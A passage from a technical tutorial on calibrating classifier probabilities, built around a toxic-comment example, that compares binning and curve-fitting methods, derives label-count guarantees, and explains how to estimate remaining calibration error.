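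Equal-width bins do not help, because stated confidences cluster at the top of the scale. In one prompt format tested in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026), 13,121 of 15,000 stated confidences (87%) were 90 or higher. Ten equal-width bins would put all of these in the top bin, treating 90 and 100 as the same score.

The natural solution is to give each common value its own bin and merge the rare values with their neighbours. Gemini's 100 would then become 0.79. This corrects the average but does not separate the right answers at 100 from the wrong ones. Adding random noise to break the ties does not improve calibration, because the resulting bins would all have the same expected rate of right answers, with fewer labels in each.

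More distinct scores are useful only if the extra detail is informative. When Beyazit and colleagues gave a model increasingly specific instructions for estimating probabilities, the number of distinct values rose from 28 to 179, but AUROC, which measures ranking, fell from 0.79 to 0.66. Dai and Wang found that confidence separated right from wrong answers better on a coarser scale, 0 to 20 instead of 0 to 100, in all seven models they tested.

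Merdjanovska and colleagues got finer-grained confidence scores by averaging the possible digits, weighted by the probabilities that the model assigns to them as it writes its confidence. If the first digit is 9 with probability 0.8 and 8 with probability 0.2, and the second is 5 with probability 0.7 and 0 with probability 0.3, the averaged confidence is 88 + 3.5, or 91.5. On the film reviews, this increased the number of distinct scores from 8 to 630.

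The extra values let users set aside fewer answers. To reach 98% accuracy by setting aside the least confident answers, users had to set aside 39.7% of answers with the written confidences and 28.1% with the averaged ones. Averaging hardly changed calibration, however. Across four datasets, ECE was 0.235 before averaging and 0.234 after, so the averaged scores still need a calibration map. The method also requires access to the digit probabilities.

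A map for written confidences is specific to the prompt that produced them. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* compares three ways of asking the same model for its confidence. The correlations between the resulting scores were all well below 0.6, and one was slightly negative. A site that rewords its prompt should therefore collect new scores and build a new map.

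### Platt scaling and temperature scaling

Smooth maps have no edges to place. Platt scaling works with the log-odds of a score s, which are z = ln(s / (1 − s)), and fits two numbers, a and b:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(az + b)).

The number a scales the log-odds, and b shifts them all by the same amount. Both are chosen to minimise log loss on the calibration set. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) points out that temperature scaling, which divides the log-odds by a single number T, is the special case in which a is 1/T and b is 0.

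Platt scaling assumes that the true log-odds are a linear function of the score's log-odds. This holds exactly if the score's log-odds follow bell curves of equal width for toxic and harmless comments. It nearly holds for the 1,000 comments at the start of this section. Dividing the odds at the middle of each score range by 3.8, which corresponds to a = 1 and b = −1.33 in Platt's formula, gives a probability within 0.03 of the observed share of toxic comments in all ten ranges. At a score of 0.95, the curve gives 0.83, the same value as the top equal-width bin, but its estimate uses all 1,000 labels rather than the six in that bin.

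Temperature scaling cannot make this correction. A score of 0.5 has log-odds of zero, and dividing zero by T gives zero, so the score stays at 0.5 even though only about 21% of such comments are toxic. Temperature scaling suits scores that are too extreme in both directions. Platt scaling is better when scores are too high throughout, which often happens when a classifier is used on data with a lower prevalence than it was built for.

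*Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) recommends Platt scaling for support vector machines and boosted trees, older classifiers whose scores typically have an S-shaped distortion. Even for these classifiers, the curve that Platt scaling uses may not fit. On the artificial dataset of Pakdaman Naeini and colleagues, a support vector machine that ranked the items almost perfectly had an ECE of 0.14. The ECE was 0.15 after Platt scaling and 0.01 after histogram binning.

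The version in scikit-learn, a widely used software library, applies the formula to the score itself instead of to its log-odds. No choice of a and b then leaves every score unchanged, so this version distorts scores that were already correct. In the 13 image-recognition experiments of Berta and colleagues, the scikit-learn version lowered squared error by 0.011, compared with 0.034 for the log-odds version.

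### How bins and curves compare in experiments

Guo and colleagues made temperature scaling popular. They trained neural networks on images and documents, fitted each correction on held-out data, and measured the ECE of the network's confidence in its chosen category. Three of their 19 combinations of dataset and network show the range of results:

| ECE, in % | Film reviews, 2 categories | CIFAR-100 photos, 100 categories | ImageNet photos, 1,000 categories |
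|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 6.63 | 16.53 | 6.28 |
| Histogram binning | 1.93 | 2.66 | 4.52 |
| Isotonic regression | 1.65 | 4.99 | 5.18 |
| BBQ | 2.27 | 5.46 | 3.51 |
| Temperature scaling | 1.84 | 1.26 | 1.99 |

(The CIFAR-100 network is a ResNet 110 and the ImageNet network a DenseNet 161.)

With two categories, the methods performed similarly. With many, temperature scaling was clearly better, beating histogram binning in 14 of the 19 combinations. Binning each category separately also reduced accuracy. On ImageNet, it raised the share of wrong answers from 22.6% to 48.3%, while temperature scaling left it unchanged. BBQ also lost its earlier advantage, and plain histogram binning had a lower ECE than BBQ in 13 of the 19 combinations.

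We can learn little from these results about a modern two-category classifier. The 2026 benchmark by Berta and colleagues is more relevant. The table gives the average reduction in squared error, in thousandths, for two-category classifiers. Negative numbers mean the correction made the probabilities worse.

| Method | Tabular data, older models (832 experiments) | Tabular data, newer models (314) | Images (13) |
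|---|---|---|---|
| Equal-width bins | 0.8 | −0.2 | 3.6 |
| Equal-mass bins | −4.4 | −3.0 | 26.0 |
| BBQ | 1.0 | 0.2 | 6.9 |
| Isotonic regression | 2.3 | 1.5 | 30.2 |
| Temperature scaling | 2.4 | 1.4 | 28.1 |
| Platt scaling, on log-odds | 3.0 | 2.5 | 33.9 |

Platt scaling did best of these six in every column. Equal-width bins did less harm than equal-mass bins on tabular data, but equal-mass bins helped far more on images, possibly because image networks give many scores close to 0 or 1, where equal-width bins are too coarse.

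The tabular averages are uncertain by up to 5 thousandths either way. No method consistently improved on the older models' own scores. Berta and colleagues used ten bins in every experiment, whatever the number of labels, so a better choice of bin number might narrow the gap. The next section covers that choice and a hybrid method that fits a curve, then bins it.

Manokhin and Grønhaug (2026), in *Classifier Calibration at Scale*, are less positive about Platt scaling. They tested 21 kinds of classifier on two-category tabular tasks, but did not evaluate histogram binning. Platt scaling improved log loss in only 49.8% of cases, while beta calibration, a similar curve with three fitted numbers, improved it in 67.1%. Some of the strongest classifiers seldom benefited from any correction.

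Part of the disagreement may come from how the studies were designed. Manokhin and Grønhaug took the calibration items out of the training data, so each corrected classifier had learned from fewer examples than the uncorrected one it was compared with. Berta and colleagues applied every correction to the same trained model. The harm that Manokhin and Grønhaug measured applies to a site that has to take its calibration labels from its training data, but not to one with separate labels.

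Neither 2026 comparison includes language models, whose tied scores weaken the case against binning. If a model gives only eight confidence values and each has enough labels for its own bin, binning doesn't merge different scores. A smooth curve is then mainly useful for the rare values, where it can use data from the common ones.

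## How many bins and how many labels

More bins let a calibration map separate items more finely, so it keeps more of the sharpness in the original scores. But each bin has fewer labels, so its estimated rate is less certain. With 1,000 labelled comments, five equal-mass bins have 200 labels each and fifty have 20. For a bin where half the comments are toxic, the standard error is 0.035 with 200 labels and 0.11 with 20.

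The best number of bins depends on the goal. A site that wants a guarantee for every bin should use fewer bins than one that wants the lowest average error, at least when each has a few thousand labels.

### A guarantee for one bin

The simplest map has a single bin and gives every comment the same probability, which is the average label p̂ in the calibration set. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far p̂ is likely to be from the true prevalence p. For n independent labels,

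P(|p̂ − p| ≥ ε) ≤ 2e^(−2nε²).

The proof takes three steps:

1. For any λ > 0, p̂ − p is at least ε exactly when e^(λn(p̂ − p)) is at least e^(λnε). A positive quantity reaches a threshold with probability at most its average divided by the threshold.
2. Because the labels are independent, the average of e^(λn(p̂ − p)) is a product of n factors, one for each label. Each factor is at most e^(λ²/8), because a label lies between 0 and 1. The probability is therefore at most e^(nλ²/8 − λnε).
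3. This is smallest at λ = 4ε, where it equals e^(−2nε²). The same argument covers an estimate that is too low, and adding the two cases gives the factor of 2.

Let α be the acceptable chance of failure. Setting the right-hand side equal to α and solving for ε gives

ε = √(ln(2/α) / (2n)).

For α = 0.1 and n = 150, ε is 0.1. With only one bin, 150 labels are therefore enough to calibrate any classifier to within 0.1 with 90% probability, as Gupta and Ramdas point out. Calibrating to within 0.05 takes about 600 labels, and to within 0.01 about 15,000.

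This map has no sharpness, but it shows how few labels calibration alone requires. According to *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026), the number of labels needed to bring ECE down to ε grows only as 1/ε², apart from logarithmic factors. Any labels beyond that are needed only for sharpness.

### A guarantee for every bin

With B equal-mass bins, each bin has about n/B labels, and Hoeffding's inequality applies to each of them. If each bin has a failure probability of at most α/B, the chance that at least one bin fails is at most the sum of these, which is α. Replacing α by α/B and n by the number of labels in a bin gives Gupta and Ramdas's result. With probability at least 1 − α, every bin rate is within

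ε = √(ln(2B/α) / (2(⌊n/B⌋ − 1)))

of the true rate. Here ⌊n/B⌋ is n/B rounded down, and the 1 accounts for a comment that marks a bin edge. For α = 0.1 the guaranteed errors are:

| Labels | 5 bins | 10 bins | 22 bins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.26 |
| 5,000 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.12 |
| 20,000 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.06 |

The number of labels per bin affects the error far more than the logarithm does. Going from five bins to ten raises the logarithm by 15% but halves the labels in each bin. Raising the confidence level from 90% to 99% also has a fairly small effect. With 1,000 labels and five bins, it increases the error from 0.11 to 0.13.

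Gupta and Ramdas suggest fixing α, plotting ε against the number of bins, and choosing a compromise by eye. They chose 5 bins for 1,000 labels, 10 for 5,000 and 22 for 20,000, and they call this judgement subjective. Naeini and colleagues had published a bound of the same form in 2014, but it was twice as large, and their proof did not address using the same data to set the bin edges and estimate the rates.

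In the earlier map built from 1,000 comments and five bins, the fourth bin had a rate of 0.45. Its true rate is between 0.34 and 0.56 according to the guarantee, while two standard errors on either side of 0.45 give a range of 0.38 to 0.52. The guaranteed range is wider because it has to hold for all five bins at once and for any true rate.

For the lowest bin, where 4 of 200 comments were toxic, an error of 0.11 is useless. Gupta, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2020), in *Distribution-free binary classification*, give a bound that shrinks when nearly all the labels in a bin agree. For a bin with N labels whose variance is V, it is

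√(2V ln(3B/α) / N) + 3 ln(3B/α) / N.

With 2,000 labels in the lowest bin, this would be 0.017, half of Hoeffding's 0.034. With the actual 200 labels it is 0.11, no better than Hoeffding's, because the second term is too large. An exact binomial interval is much narrower here. It runs from about 0.4% to 5.7% at 98% confidence, a level chosen so that five such intervals hold together with 90% confidence.

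These bounds all require independent labels. If the 1,000 comments came from threads of five whose labels always agreed, they would count as only 200 independent labels, and the error bound with five bins would rise from 0.11 to 0.24. *Finite-sample Calibration Guarantees for Binary Segmentation* handles this problem for pixels by replacing Hoeffding's inequality with one that accounts for how strongly each pixel's label influences the others. It obtains tight guarantees from as few as 50 images because each image contains so many pixels. A site could try the same approach with threads, but it would have to estimate how strongly the labels within a thread depend on each other.

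### Using the same labels for edges and rates

Gupta and Ramdas showed that the calibration set doesn't need to be split, with one part setting the equal-mass edges and the other supplying the bin rates. Earlier proofs split it because the edges come from the calibration scores, and using the same comments again to estimate the rates seems to break the independence that Hoeffding's inequality requires.

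Suppose 1,001 comments have different scores, and the site splits them at the median, which is 0.4. From the median, we learn only that 500 of the other comments score below 0.4 and 500 score above it. The lower 500 therefore behave like 500 fresh comments drawn at random from all comments that score below 0.4, and their labels are independent draws with that bin's true rate. The same reasoning works for any number of bin edges.

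The proof leaves the comment at the median out of the average because its score is exactly 0.4. Putting it back changes a bin rate by at most 1/⌊n/B⌋, which is 0.005 with 200 labels per bin.

The argument requires bin edges that do not depend on the labels, which excludes isotonic regression. It also requires distinct scores, but language models often write out the same score for different inputs. To make the proof valid for tied scores, Gupta and Ramdas add a tiny random number to every score, both when building the map and when using it.

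### The credit-default experiment

Gupta and Ramdas tested the bounds on records of 30,000 credit card customers, predicting who would default. They trained a logistic regression on 10,000 customers and applied Platt scaling using another 5,000. From the remaining 15,000 they repeatedly drew calibration sets of different sizes, each with a separate test set of 5,000, and built maps with ten bins.

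The number of labels needed to get errors of at most 0.1 with 90% probability depends on whether all ten bins must be within 0.1 at once, or only the bin of a randomly chosen customer. The guarantee for a random customer is weaker, because it allows one bin in ten to be badly wrong every time. It needs fewer labels because the number of bins, B, drops out of the logarithm.

| Basis | What it covers | Labels |
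|---|---|---|
| Older bound, split calibration set | random customer | 17,500 |
| New bound, no split | every bin | 2,900 |
| New bound, no split | random customer | 1,500 |
| Experiment, split calibration set | random customer | 1,000 |
| Experiment, no split | random customer | 500 |

The figure of 17,500 assumes, in the older bound's favor, that a constant in the proof could be reduced from 2,000 to 100. With the constant of 2,000, setting the bin edges alone would take about 166,000 labels.

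Splitting the calibration set also hurts in practice, so there is little reason to do it when the bins are equal-mass. With 1,000 labels, the error was within 0.05 for about 79% of customers without a split and 63% with one.

The new bound requires three times as many labels as the experiment needed, partly because it has to cover bins with a true rate of one half, where labels vary most. With 3,000 or more labels, the bound for a random customer closely matched the measured results. Equal-width bins and isotonic regression also did well for a random customer, but they failed when every bin had to be accurate, because some of their bins held very few labels.

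### Splitting the error into calibration and sharpness

Gupta and Ramdas's formula measures what extra bins cost but not what they gain. Sun, Song and Hero (2023), in *Minimum-Risk Recalibration of Classifiers*, put both on the same scale. Let Z be the raw score, h(Z) the probability that the map gives, and E[Y | Z] the true chance of label 1 at that score. They define the risk of the map as the average squared difference between h(Z) and E[Y | Z], and show that

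risk = E[(h(Z) − E[Y | h(Z)])²] + E[(E[Y | h(Z)] − E[Y | Z])²].

The first term is the calibration error, or how far the estimated bin rates are from the true ones. The second is the sharpness lost by giving different items the same probability. The cross term from expanding the square is zero because, within a bin, the error in the bin rate is constant and the differences between the items' true chances and their average cancel out.

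In the mixed top bin from an earlier example, half of the comments had a 60% chance of being toxic and half had a 90% chance, so the true bin rate was 0.75. Suppose the estimated rate is 0.80. The calibration part of the risk is 0.05² = 0.0025 and the sharpness part is 0.15² = 0.0225, which add up to 0.025. Computing the risk directly also gives (0.20² + 0.10²)/2 = 0.025. More labels would reduce only the calibration part.

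Sun and colleagues then bound each part for equal-mass bins. The calibration part is at most of order B/n, ignoring logarithms, by the argument already given. The bound on the sharpness part requires assumptions about the classifier:

- The scores have no ties.
- The chance of label 1 never falls as the score rises.
- The chance does not rise too fast. Between any two scores, it rises by at most K times the share of items that lie between them.

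Under these assumptions the sharpness part is at most of order K²/B². Each bin holds about 1/B of the items, so the chance varies by about K/B at most within it. Adding the two parts gives a total of the form

aB/n + c/B²,

which is smallest when B³ = 2cn/a. The best number of bins therefore grows as the cube root of the number of labels, and the risk falls as n^(−2/3). Eight times as many labels allow twice as many bins and cut the squared error to a quarter. Naeini and colleagues had suggested B ≈ n^(1/3) in 2014, based on older theory about histograms.

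The constants can be worked out for a classifier whose scores are already calibrated and spread evenly from 0 to 1. A bin of width 1/B has a sharpness loss of 1/(12B²), as Sun and colleagues note. The variance of a label averages about 1/6 across the bins, so with n labels the calibration part is about B/(6n). The sum of the two is smallest at B = n^(1/3), which is 10 bins for 1,000 labels.

In simulations, Sun and colleagues drew a single feature from a bell curve centred at −2 for label 0 and at 2 for label 1, and used a classifier whose log-odds were a quarter of the true ones. The calibration part grew as B^0.93 and fell as n^−0.97, close to the predicted exponents of 1 and −1. The sharpness part fell as B^−1.75, somewhat more slowly than predicted.

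The rule describes only how the number of bins should grow. With Sun and colleagues' example constant, their proof requires about 128,000 labels for ten bins. The best number of bins also depends on K, which a site does not know.

A classifier for a rare class can need many more bins than the cube root of n. In the previous section's set of 1,000 comments, 50 were toxic, and within the top tenth of the comments the toxic share ranged from about one in eight to five in six. With ten equal-mass bins, the sharpness loss is about ten times the calibration error. If the observed rates were the true ones, about 30 bins would give the lowest total of the two. If the chance jumps so abruptly that no reasonable K exists, Sun and colleagues can bound the sharpness loss only by 2/B. With that bound, the same calculation gives a number of bins that grows as the square root of n.

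### Why the two recommendations differ

Gupta and Ramdas suggest 5 bins for 1,000 labels, 10 for 5,000 and 22 for 20,000. Taking the cube root of the number of labels gives 10, 17 and 27 bins instead. The table shows what each approach takes into account, for 1,000 labels and evenly spread, calibrated scores. Its last three columns are in thousandths.

| Bins | Guaranteed error in every bin | Calibration part | Sharpness part | Total squared error |
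|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.06 | 0.33 | 20.83 | 21.17 |
| 5 | 0.11 | 0.83 | 3.33 | 4.17 |
| 10 | 0.16 | 1.67 | 0.83 | 2.50 |
| 20 | 0.25 | 3.33 | 0.21 | 3.54 |
| 50 | 0.43 | 8.33 | 0.03 | 8.37 |

Going from five bins to ten cuts the average squared error by 40% but raises the guaranteed error from 0.11 to 0.16. The guaranteed error, from Gupta and Ramdas, is a bound on the error in the worst bin that allows for an unlucky sample, whereas Sun and colleagues average the squared error over all items. With ten bins, the typical error in a bin's rate is about 0.04, a quarter of the guaranteed error. Sun and colleagues also assume that the true chance rises smoothly with the score. Gupta and Ramdas don't need this assumption because their guarantee doesn't cover sharpness.

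For a fixed guaranteed error, the number of bins allowed grows almost in proportion to the number of labels, so with enough labels it exceeds their cube root. A site with a million labels that accepts an error of 0.06 could have about 750 bins, while the cube root of a million is only 100.

*Recalibrating Many Questions with Few Labels* (2026) proves that the squared error of an estimated map cannot in general fall faster than n^(−2/3), but that this limit does not apply to calibration error. For example, giving every item the overall average label has an expected squared calibration error of at most 1/(4n), which is much smaller.

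The guarantee is more useful to a site that acts on individual bin rates. If a site removes every comment in bins above 80%, for example, one badly estimated bin could cause many wrong removals. The average error matters more when the probabilities feed into many different decisions, or when a site wants the best estimate for each comment. Squared error is a reasonable general measure in these cases. *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* (Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues, 2025) proves that a single equal-mass map can compete with the best rising map under every proper loss, so sites that weigh mistakes differently can share one map.

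Cross-validation avoids having to guess K. The site builds maps with different numbers of bins on part of its labels, measures their squared error on the rest, rotates the parts, and keeps the number of bins with the lowest average. *Generalized Venn and Venn-Abers Calibration with Applications in Conformal Prediction* (2025) recommends this way of choosing. It does not have to be very precise. In the evenly spread example, any number of bins from 7 to 15 gives a squared error within 15% of the minimum, and Sun and colleagues also found a flat minimum in their simulations. (Testing whether a classifier is calibrated at all follows a different rule. In *Why Constants Matter in Distribution Testing* (2026), the largest useful number of bins grows with the square of the number of labels.)

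### Fitting a curve before binning

Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019), in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, found a way to have many bins with few labels. Their method has three steps, each with its own part of the calibration set:

1. Fit a smooth curve to the scores and labels, for example with Platt scaling.
2. Divide the fitted values into equal-mass bins.
3. Replace each fitted value by the average fitted value in its bin.

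Ordinary histogram binning averages the labels instead. That average is noisier because labels are 0 or 1, while the fitted values within a bin are all similar. Suppose a bin holds 200 comments, 45% of them toxic, with fitted values spread evenly between 0.35 and 0.55. The standard error is 0.035 for the average label but only 0.004 for the average fitted value. The curve has its own error, but it has only a few parameters, estimated from every label in the first part.

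The gain comes entirely from averaging the curve's values instead of the labels. A rising curve keeps the comments in the same order, so they fall into the same equal-mass bins, and averaging their labels would give the same map as without the curve.

Histogram binning needs a number of labels proportional to B/ε² to reduce the calibration error to ε, while the hybrid needs a number proportional to 1/ε² + B. For 20 bins and an error of 0.05, ignoring constants, histogram binning needs 8,000 labels and the hybrid needs 420. The hybrid's second and third steps do not use labels, so a site could run them on unlabelled comments and use all its labels to fit the curve.

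The saving depends on the curve having the right shape. Kumar and colleagues prove that, with enough data, the hybrid's squared calibration error is at most twice that of the best curve in the chosen family, plus ε². If no curve in the family fits, as with the support vector machine in the previous section, more labels do not help. Sun and colleagues make the same comparison using total risk. The hybrid's risk falls roughly as 1/n if the family contains the true curve, but otherwise never reaches zero.

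Kumar and colleagues tested histogram binning and the hybrid on artificial data where the curve had the right shape. With 2,000 labels, going from 5 bins to 20 multiplied histogram binning's squared calibration error by 3.7, close to the predicted factor of 4. The hybrid's error hardly changed. They also recalibrated an image classifier with ten categories, using 1,000 photos and 100 bins per category. The hybrid's calibration error was 35% lower than histogram binning's. When they limited both methods to an average calibration error of 2%, the hybrid could use more bins, and its overall squared error was 9% lower.

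In Gupta and Ramdas's credit-default experiment, the hybrid was nearly the best method with 1,000 labels. With 3,000 labels it matched plain binning except at small errors, and with 7,000, plain binning was better. This is expected if the hybrid's curve fits well but not perfectly, because the curve's error stays fixed while the sampling error shrinks as labels are added. The number of labels at which plain binning overtakes the hybrid will differ for other classifiers, but a site with about 1,000 labels should probably try the hybrid first.

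### Why a guarantee without assumptions needs bins

A site could also stop after fitting the curve and keep its smooth output. This loses no sharpness, but it gives up any calibration guarantee that holds for all data. Gupta, Podkopaev and Ramdas proved that for any method that maps different scores to different probabilities, there are data on which the calibration error does not go to zero, however many labels the site collects. Such methods include Platt scaling, temperature scaling and beta calibration.

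The proof compares two kinds of data that look the same. In one, every comment has a 50% chance of being toxic, whatever its score. In the other, all comments with exactly the same score have the same label, toxic or harmless, but the labels alternate across scores in such a fine and irregular pattern that they look random. If scores are continuous, no score occurs twice in the calibration set, so no finite number of labels is enough to tell the two cases apart.

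Suppose a method guarantees an error of at most ε with probability 1 − α on all data. The range from h(x) − ε to h(x) + ε must then usually contain the true chance at that score. With fixed labels, the true chance is the label itself, so the range must usually contain the label. The method cannot distinguish this case from the one where every chance is 50%, so there the range must usually contain both the label, which is 0 or 1, and the true chance, 0.5. A range containing both is at least 0.5 wide. Each requirement can fail with probability α, so the average width is at least 0.5 − α. The width is 2ε, so ε is at least 0.2 when α = 0.1.

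Binning avoids this by assigning the same probability to many scores. The calibration set then contains many labels for each output probability, and their average converges to the bin's true rate even when the labels within the bin follow an irregular pattern.

Despite the theorem, Platt scaling can work well on real data, where the chance of label 1 rarely jumps back and forth between neighbouring scores. It did better than binning in most of the comparisons in the previous section. But there is no way to rule out a bad case for Platt scaling without assuming some smoothness, so Gupta and colleagues recommend some form of binning as the last step.

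Discrete outputs are necessary for such a guarantee but not sufficient. The hybrid's outputs are discrete, but they come from the fitted curve, so they can be wrong in every bin if the curve is wrong. Only averaging the labels in each bin gives Gupta and Ramdas's guarantee, which holds only while new comments come from the same population as the calibration set.

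## Measuring the calibration error that remains

The guarantees in the previous section limit how wrong a map is likely to be. To find out how wrong a particular map is, a site has to test it. The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE), which for a predictor h is

ECE = E |E[Y | h(X)] − h(X)|.

Each prediction has a gap between its value and the true share of items with label 1. ECE is the average size of this gap over all items, whatever its direction. Nobody knows the true shares, so the standard estimate sorts n labelled test items into bins and compares averages:

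estimated ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |mean prediction in bin b − share of label 1 in bin b|.

For the raw scores in the example with 1,000 comments and five bins of 200, this gives:

| Mean raw score | Share toxic | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 0.19 | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 0.74 | 0.45 | 0.29 |
| 0.93 | 0.75 | 0.18 |

Each bin holds a fifth of the comments, so the ECE is the sum of the gaps divided by five, 0.85/5, or 0.17. It equals the difference between the average score of 0.47 and the prevalence of 0.30, but only because the scores are too high in every bin. Many researchers average the squared gaps instead, which gives large gaps more weight. Here the average squared gap is 0.038, and its square root is 0.20.

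### Why the test needs fresh labels

The map has a measured ECE of zero, by construction, on the 1,000 comments the site used to build it, but its true ECE is not zero. The five bin rates have standard errors between 0.01 and 0.035, so a map like this one has a true ECE of about 0.02 on average. With fifty bins of 20 comments each, the average true ECE would be about 0.06, but the measured ECE on the same 1,000 comments would still be zero.

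Fresh labels remove this problem but have their own sampling error. *On the Usefulness of the Fit-on-the-Test View on Evaluating Calibration of Classifiers* (2022) points out that estimating ECE with bins amounts to fitting a second calibration map, this time to the test labels, and measuring how far the predictions are from it.

### Sampling noise inflates the estimate

Even if the five bin rates were exactly right, the observed shares in a test on 1,000 fresh comments would differ from them by chance. ECE uses the absolute value of each gap, so positive and negative gaps don't cancel, and the estimated ECE would average about 0.02 instead of 0. If the map's true ECE is 0.02, the estimate averages about 0.03.

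This bias grows with the square root of the ratio of test bins to test labels. For a perfectly calibrated classifier with scores spread evenly from 0 to 1, the average estimated calibration error from 1,000 test labels is 0.02 with 5 bins, 0.03 with 10, 0.07 with 50 and 0.10 with 100.

Noise biases large gaps much less. In the fourth bin of raw scores, the gap of 0.29 is about eight standard errors, so noise makes it too large as often as too small. The estimate of 0.17 for the raw scores is therefore nearly unbiased, while an estimate of 0.03 for the corrected scores may be mostly noise. The same bias makes small groups look worse calibrated than large ones, as discussed in a later section.

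Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020) measured the bias by simulation in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*. They fitted smooth curves to the outputs of ten image classifiers and generated artificial data from the curves, so they knew the true error. Equal-mass test bins gave less bias than equal-width ones, although 15 equal-width bins were the most common choice in the field. In another simulation, with evenly spread scores, they needed more than 10,000 labels to reliably detect a calibration error of 2%. With fewer than 500 labels, they could reliably detect only errors above 10%.

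### Coarse test bins hide error

Wide test bins reduce noise, but they can hide errors in continuous scores. Suppose a smooth map gives 0.70 to 100 comments, of which 60 are toxic, and 0.80 to another 100, of which 90 are toxic. Both scores are off by 0.10. If one test bin covers both groups, the average score and the share of toxic comments are both 0.75, so the measured gap is zero.

Kumar and colleagues prove that, apart from noise, binning can only lower the measured calibration error. For any set of test bins and any continuous score that never repeats, they construct data on which the binned error is zero but the true error is at least 0.49.

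"Verified Uncertainty Calibration" reports an experiment suggesting that wide bins hide some of the calibration error. An image classifier was recalibrated by Platt scaling on 20,000 ImageNet photos. Another 5,000 were used to set equal-mass test bins, and 25,000 more to measure the error. The root-mean-square gap between confidence and accuracy was about 0.02 with 15 bins and at least twice that with finer bins. Noise also raises an uncorrected estimate as bins are added, but with 25,000 labels the effect is small. With 50 bins, for example, noise would add at most 0.0005 to the squared error, while a rise from 0.02 to 0.04 adds 0.0012.

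This weakens the evidence for smooth maps from older comparisons that relied on ECE with a few bins, such as the one by Guo and colleagues. But ECE also favours binned maps in one respect, because it ignores the sharpness they lose.

### Correcting for the noise

Suppose the site tests its five-bin map on 1,000 fresh comments, and 200 of them again fall in each bin:

| Map's probability | Toxic comments | Share toxic | Gap |
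|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 6 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| 0.08 | 14 | 0.07 | 0.01 |
| 0.20 | 46 | 0.23 | 0.03 |
| 0.45 | 82 | 0.41 | 0.04 |
| 0.75 | 156 | 0.78 | 0.03 |

The estimated ECE is 0.024, and the average squared gap is 0.00072. Kumar and colleagues recommend an estimator from meteorology that subtracts the part due to noise. For a bin with prediction s, N test items and an observed share ŷ, it replaces the squared gap by

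(s − ŷ)² − ŷ(1 − ŷ) / (N − 1).

The second term estimates the sampling variance of ŷ. It averages 0.00069 over the five bins, and subtracting it leaves 0.00003. Chance would therefore produce nearly all of the measured error even with a perfect map. But the corrected figure has a standard error of about 0.0005, so the true error could still be as large as 0.03. The corrected figure can also be negative.

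The formula above equals the average of a product over all pairs of different comments in the bin. To get the product for a pair, we subtract the prediction from each label and multiply the two differences. The correction works because the chance parts of the two labels are independent, so the product is, on average, the square of the true gap.

Kumar and colleagues show that the number of labels needed to get within 50% of the true squared error is proportional to the number of bins B for the uncorrected estimator and to √B for the corrected one. With 100 bins, the corrected estimator needs roughly a tenth as many labels. In an experiment with an image classifier, its estimates from small samples were much closer to the error measured on all 7,000 test photos.

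Chatterjee and Barber (2026), in *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration*, extend multiplying differences to continuous scores, where no two comments share a prediction. They sort the test comments by score, multiply the differences of each pair of neighbours and average the products. On average, the result never exceeds the true squared error and falls short of it by at most (V + 1)/n, where V is the total up-and-down movement of the gap across the score range and n is the number of labels. If V is 2 and there are 1,000 labels, the shortfall is at most 0.003.

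Roelofs and colleagues keep the ordinary estimate but use the data to choose the number of test bins. They start with two equal-mass bins, add one at a time, and stop just before the shares of label 1 no longer rise with the score. The shares in small bins tend to fall out of order by chance, so the rule gives fewer bins when labels are scarce. They used each measure to choose between histogram binning, temperature scaling and isotonic regression for the ten image classifiers. With their rule, they chose the method with the lowest error according to the fitted curves in seven cases, compared with three when they used 15 equal-width bins. Their estimator was less biased than the one that subtracts noise for realistic classifiers, but more biased for perfectly calibrated ones. Their rule is unsuitable where the chance of label 1 does not rise with the score.

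Subtracting the variance corrects squared gaps, but not the absolute gaps in ECE. Berta, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *V-ECE*, prove that no unbiased estimator of the absolute version exists, even in a very simple setting. They instead propose an estimator that errs on the low side. It uses some of the labels to learn whether the predictions are too high or too low at each score, and the rest to measure the gap in that direction. A wrong guess about the direction lowers the estimate, so noise cannot inflate it on average. In a benchmark with known true errors, it was among the most accurate of 17 estimators for two-class problems.

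An estimate that tends to be too low cannot show that a smooth map is well calibrated, so *Measuring Uncertainty Calibration* (Ciosek, Felicioni and colleagues, 2025) derives upper bounds on calibration error. One bound requires a limit on how much the true chance moves up and down in total across the score range. This limit is 1 if the chance never falls as the score rises. Another bound doesn't need this assumption, but requires the site to add a small random amount to every score. This smooths the relationship between score and chance enough to estimate it safely, and caused almost no loss of performance in the paper's experiments.

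### Reliability diagrams and validity plots

A reliability diagram shows where a site's map is wrong, which a single number cannot show. It plots the share of label 1 in each test bin against the average prediction, and calibrated predictions lie on the diagonal. All five points for the raw comment scores lie below the diagonal, and the fourth is farthest from it.

The choice of bins affects what a reliability diagram shows. Tygert (2021), in *Cumulative deviation of a subpopulation from the full population*, gives an artificial example with a subpopulation of 5,000 in a full population of 50,000. The difference between their outcomes, as a function of score, has a narrow notch near 0.25. Diagrams with 10 bins blur the notch. With 50 equal-mass bins, the notch is visible but hard to distinguish from noise.

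Reliability diagrams also omit sharpness. A model that always predicts the prevalence appears as a single point on the diagonal, which looks perfect. *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2024) recommends showing sharpness in the same plot, and finds this crucial for comparing histogram binning with isotonic regression.

Gupta and Ramdas propose validity plots, which show, for every ε, the share of items whose prediction is within ε of the true rate. For the raw comment scores, the plot would reach 20% at ε = 0.02, 40% at 0.11, 60% at 0.18, 80% at 0.25 and 100% at 0.29. The area above the curve equals the ECE, which is 0.17. The plot shows whether a moderate ECE comes from small errors everywhere or a large error in one bin, but not which scores are wrong or in which direction.

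### Cumulative differences

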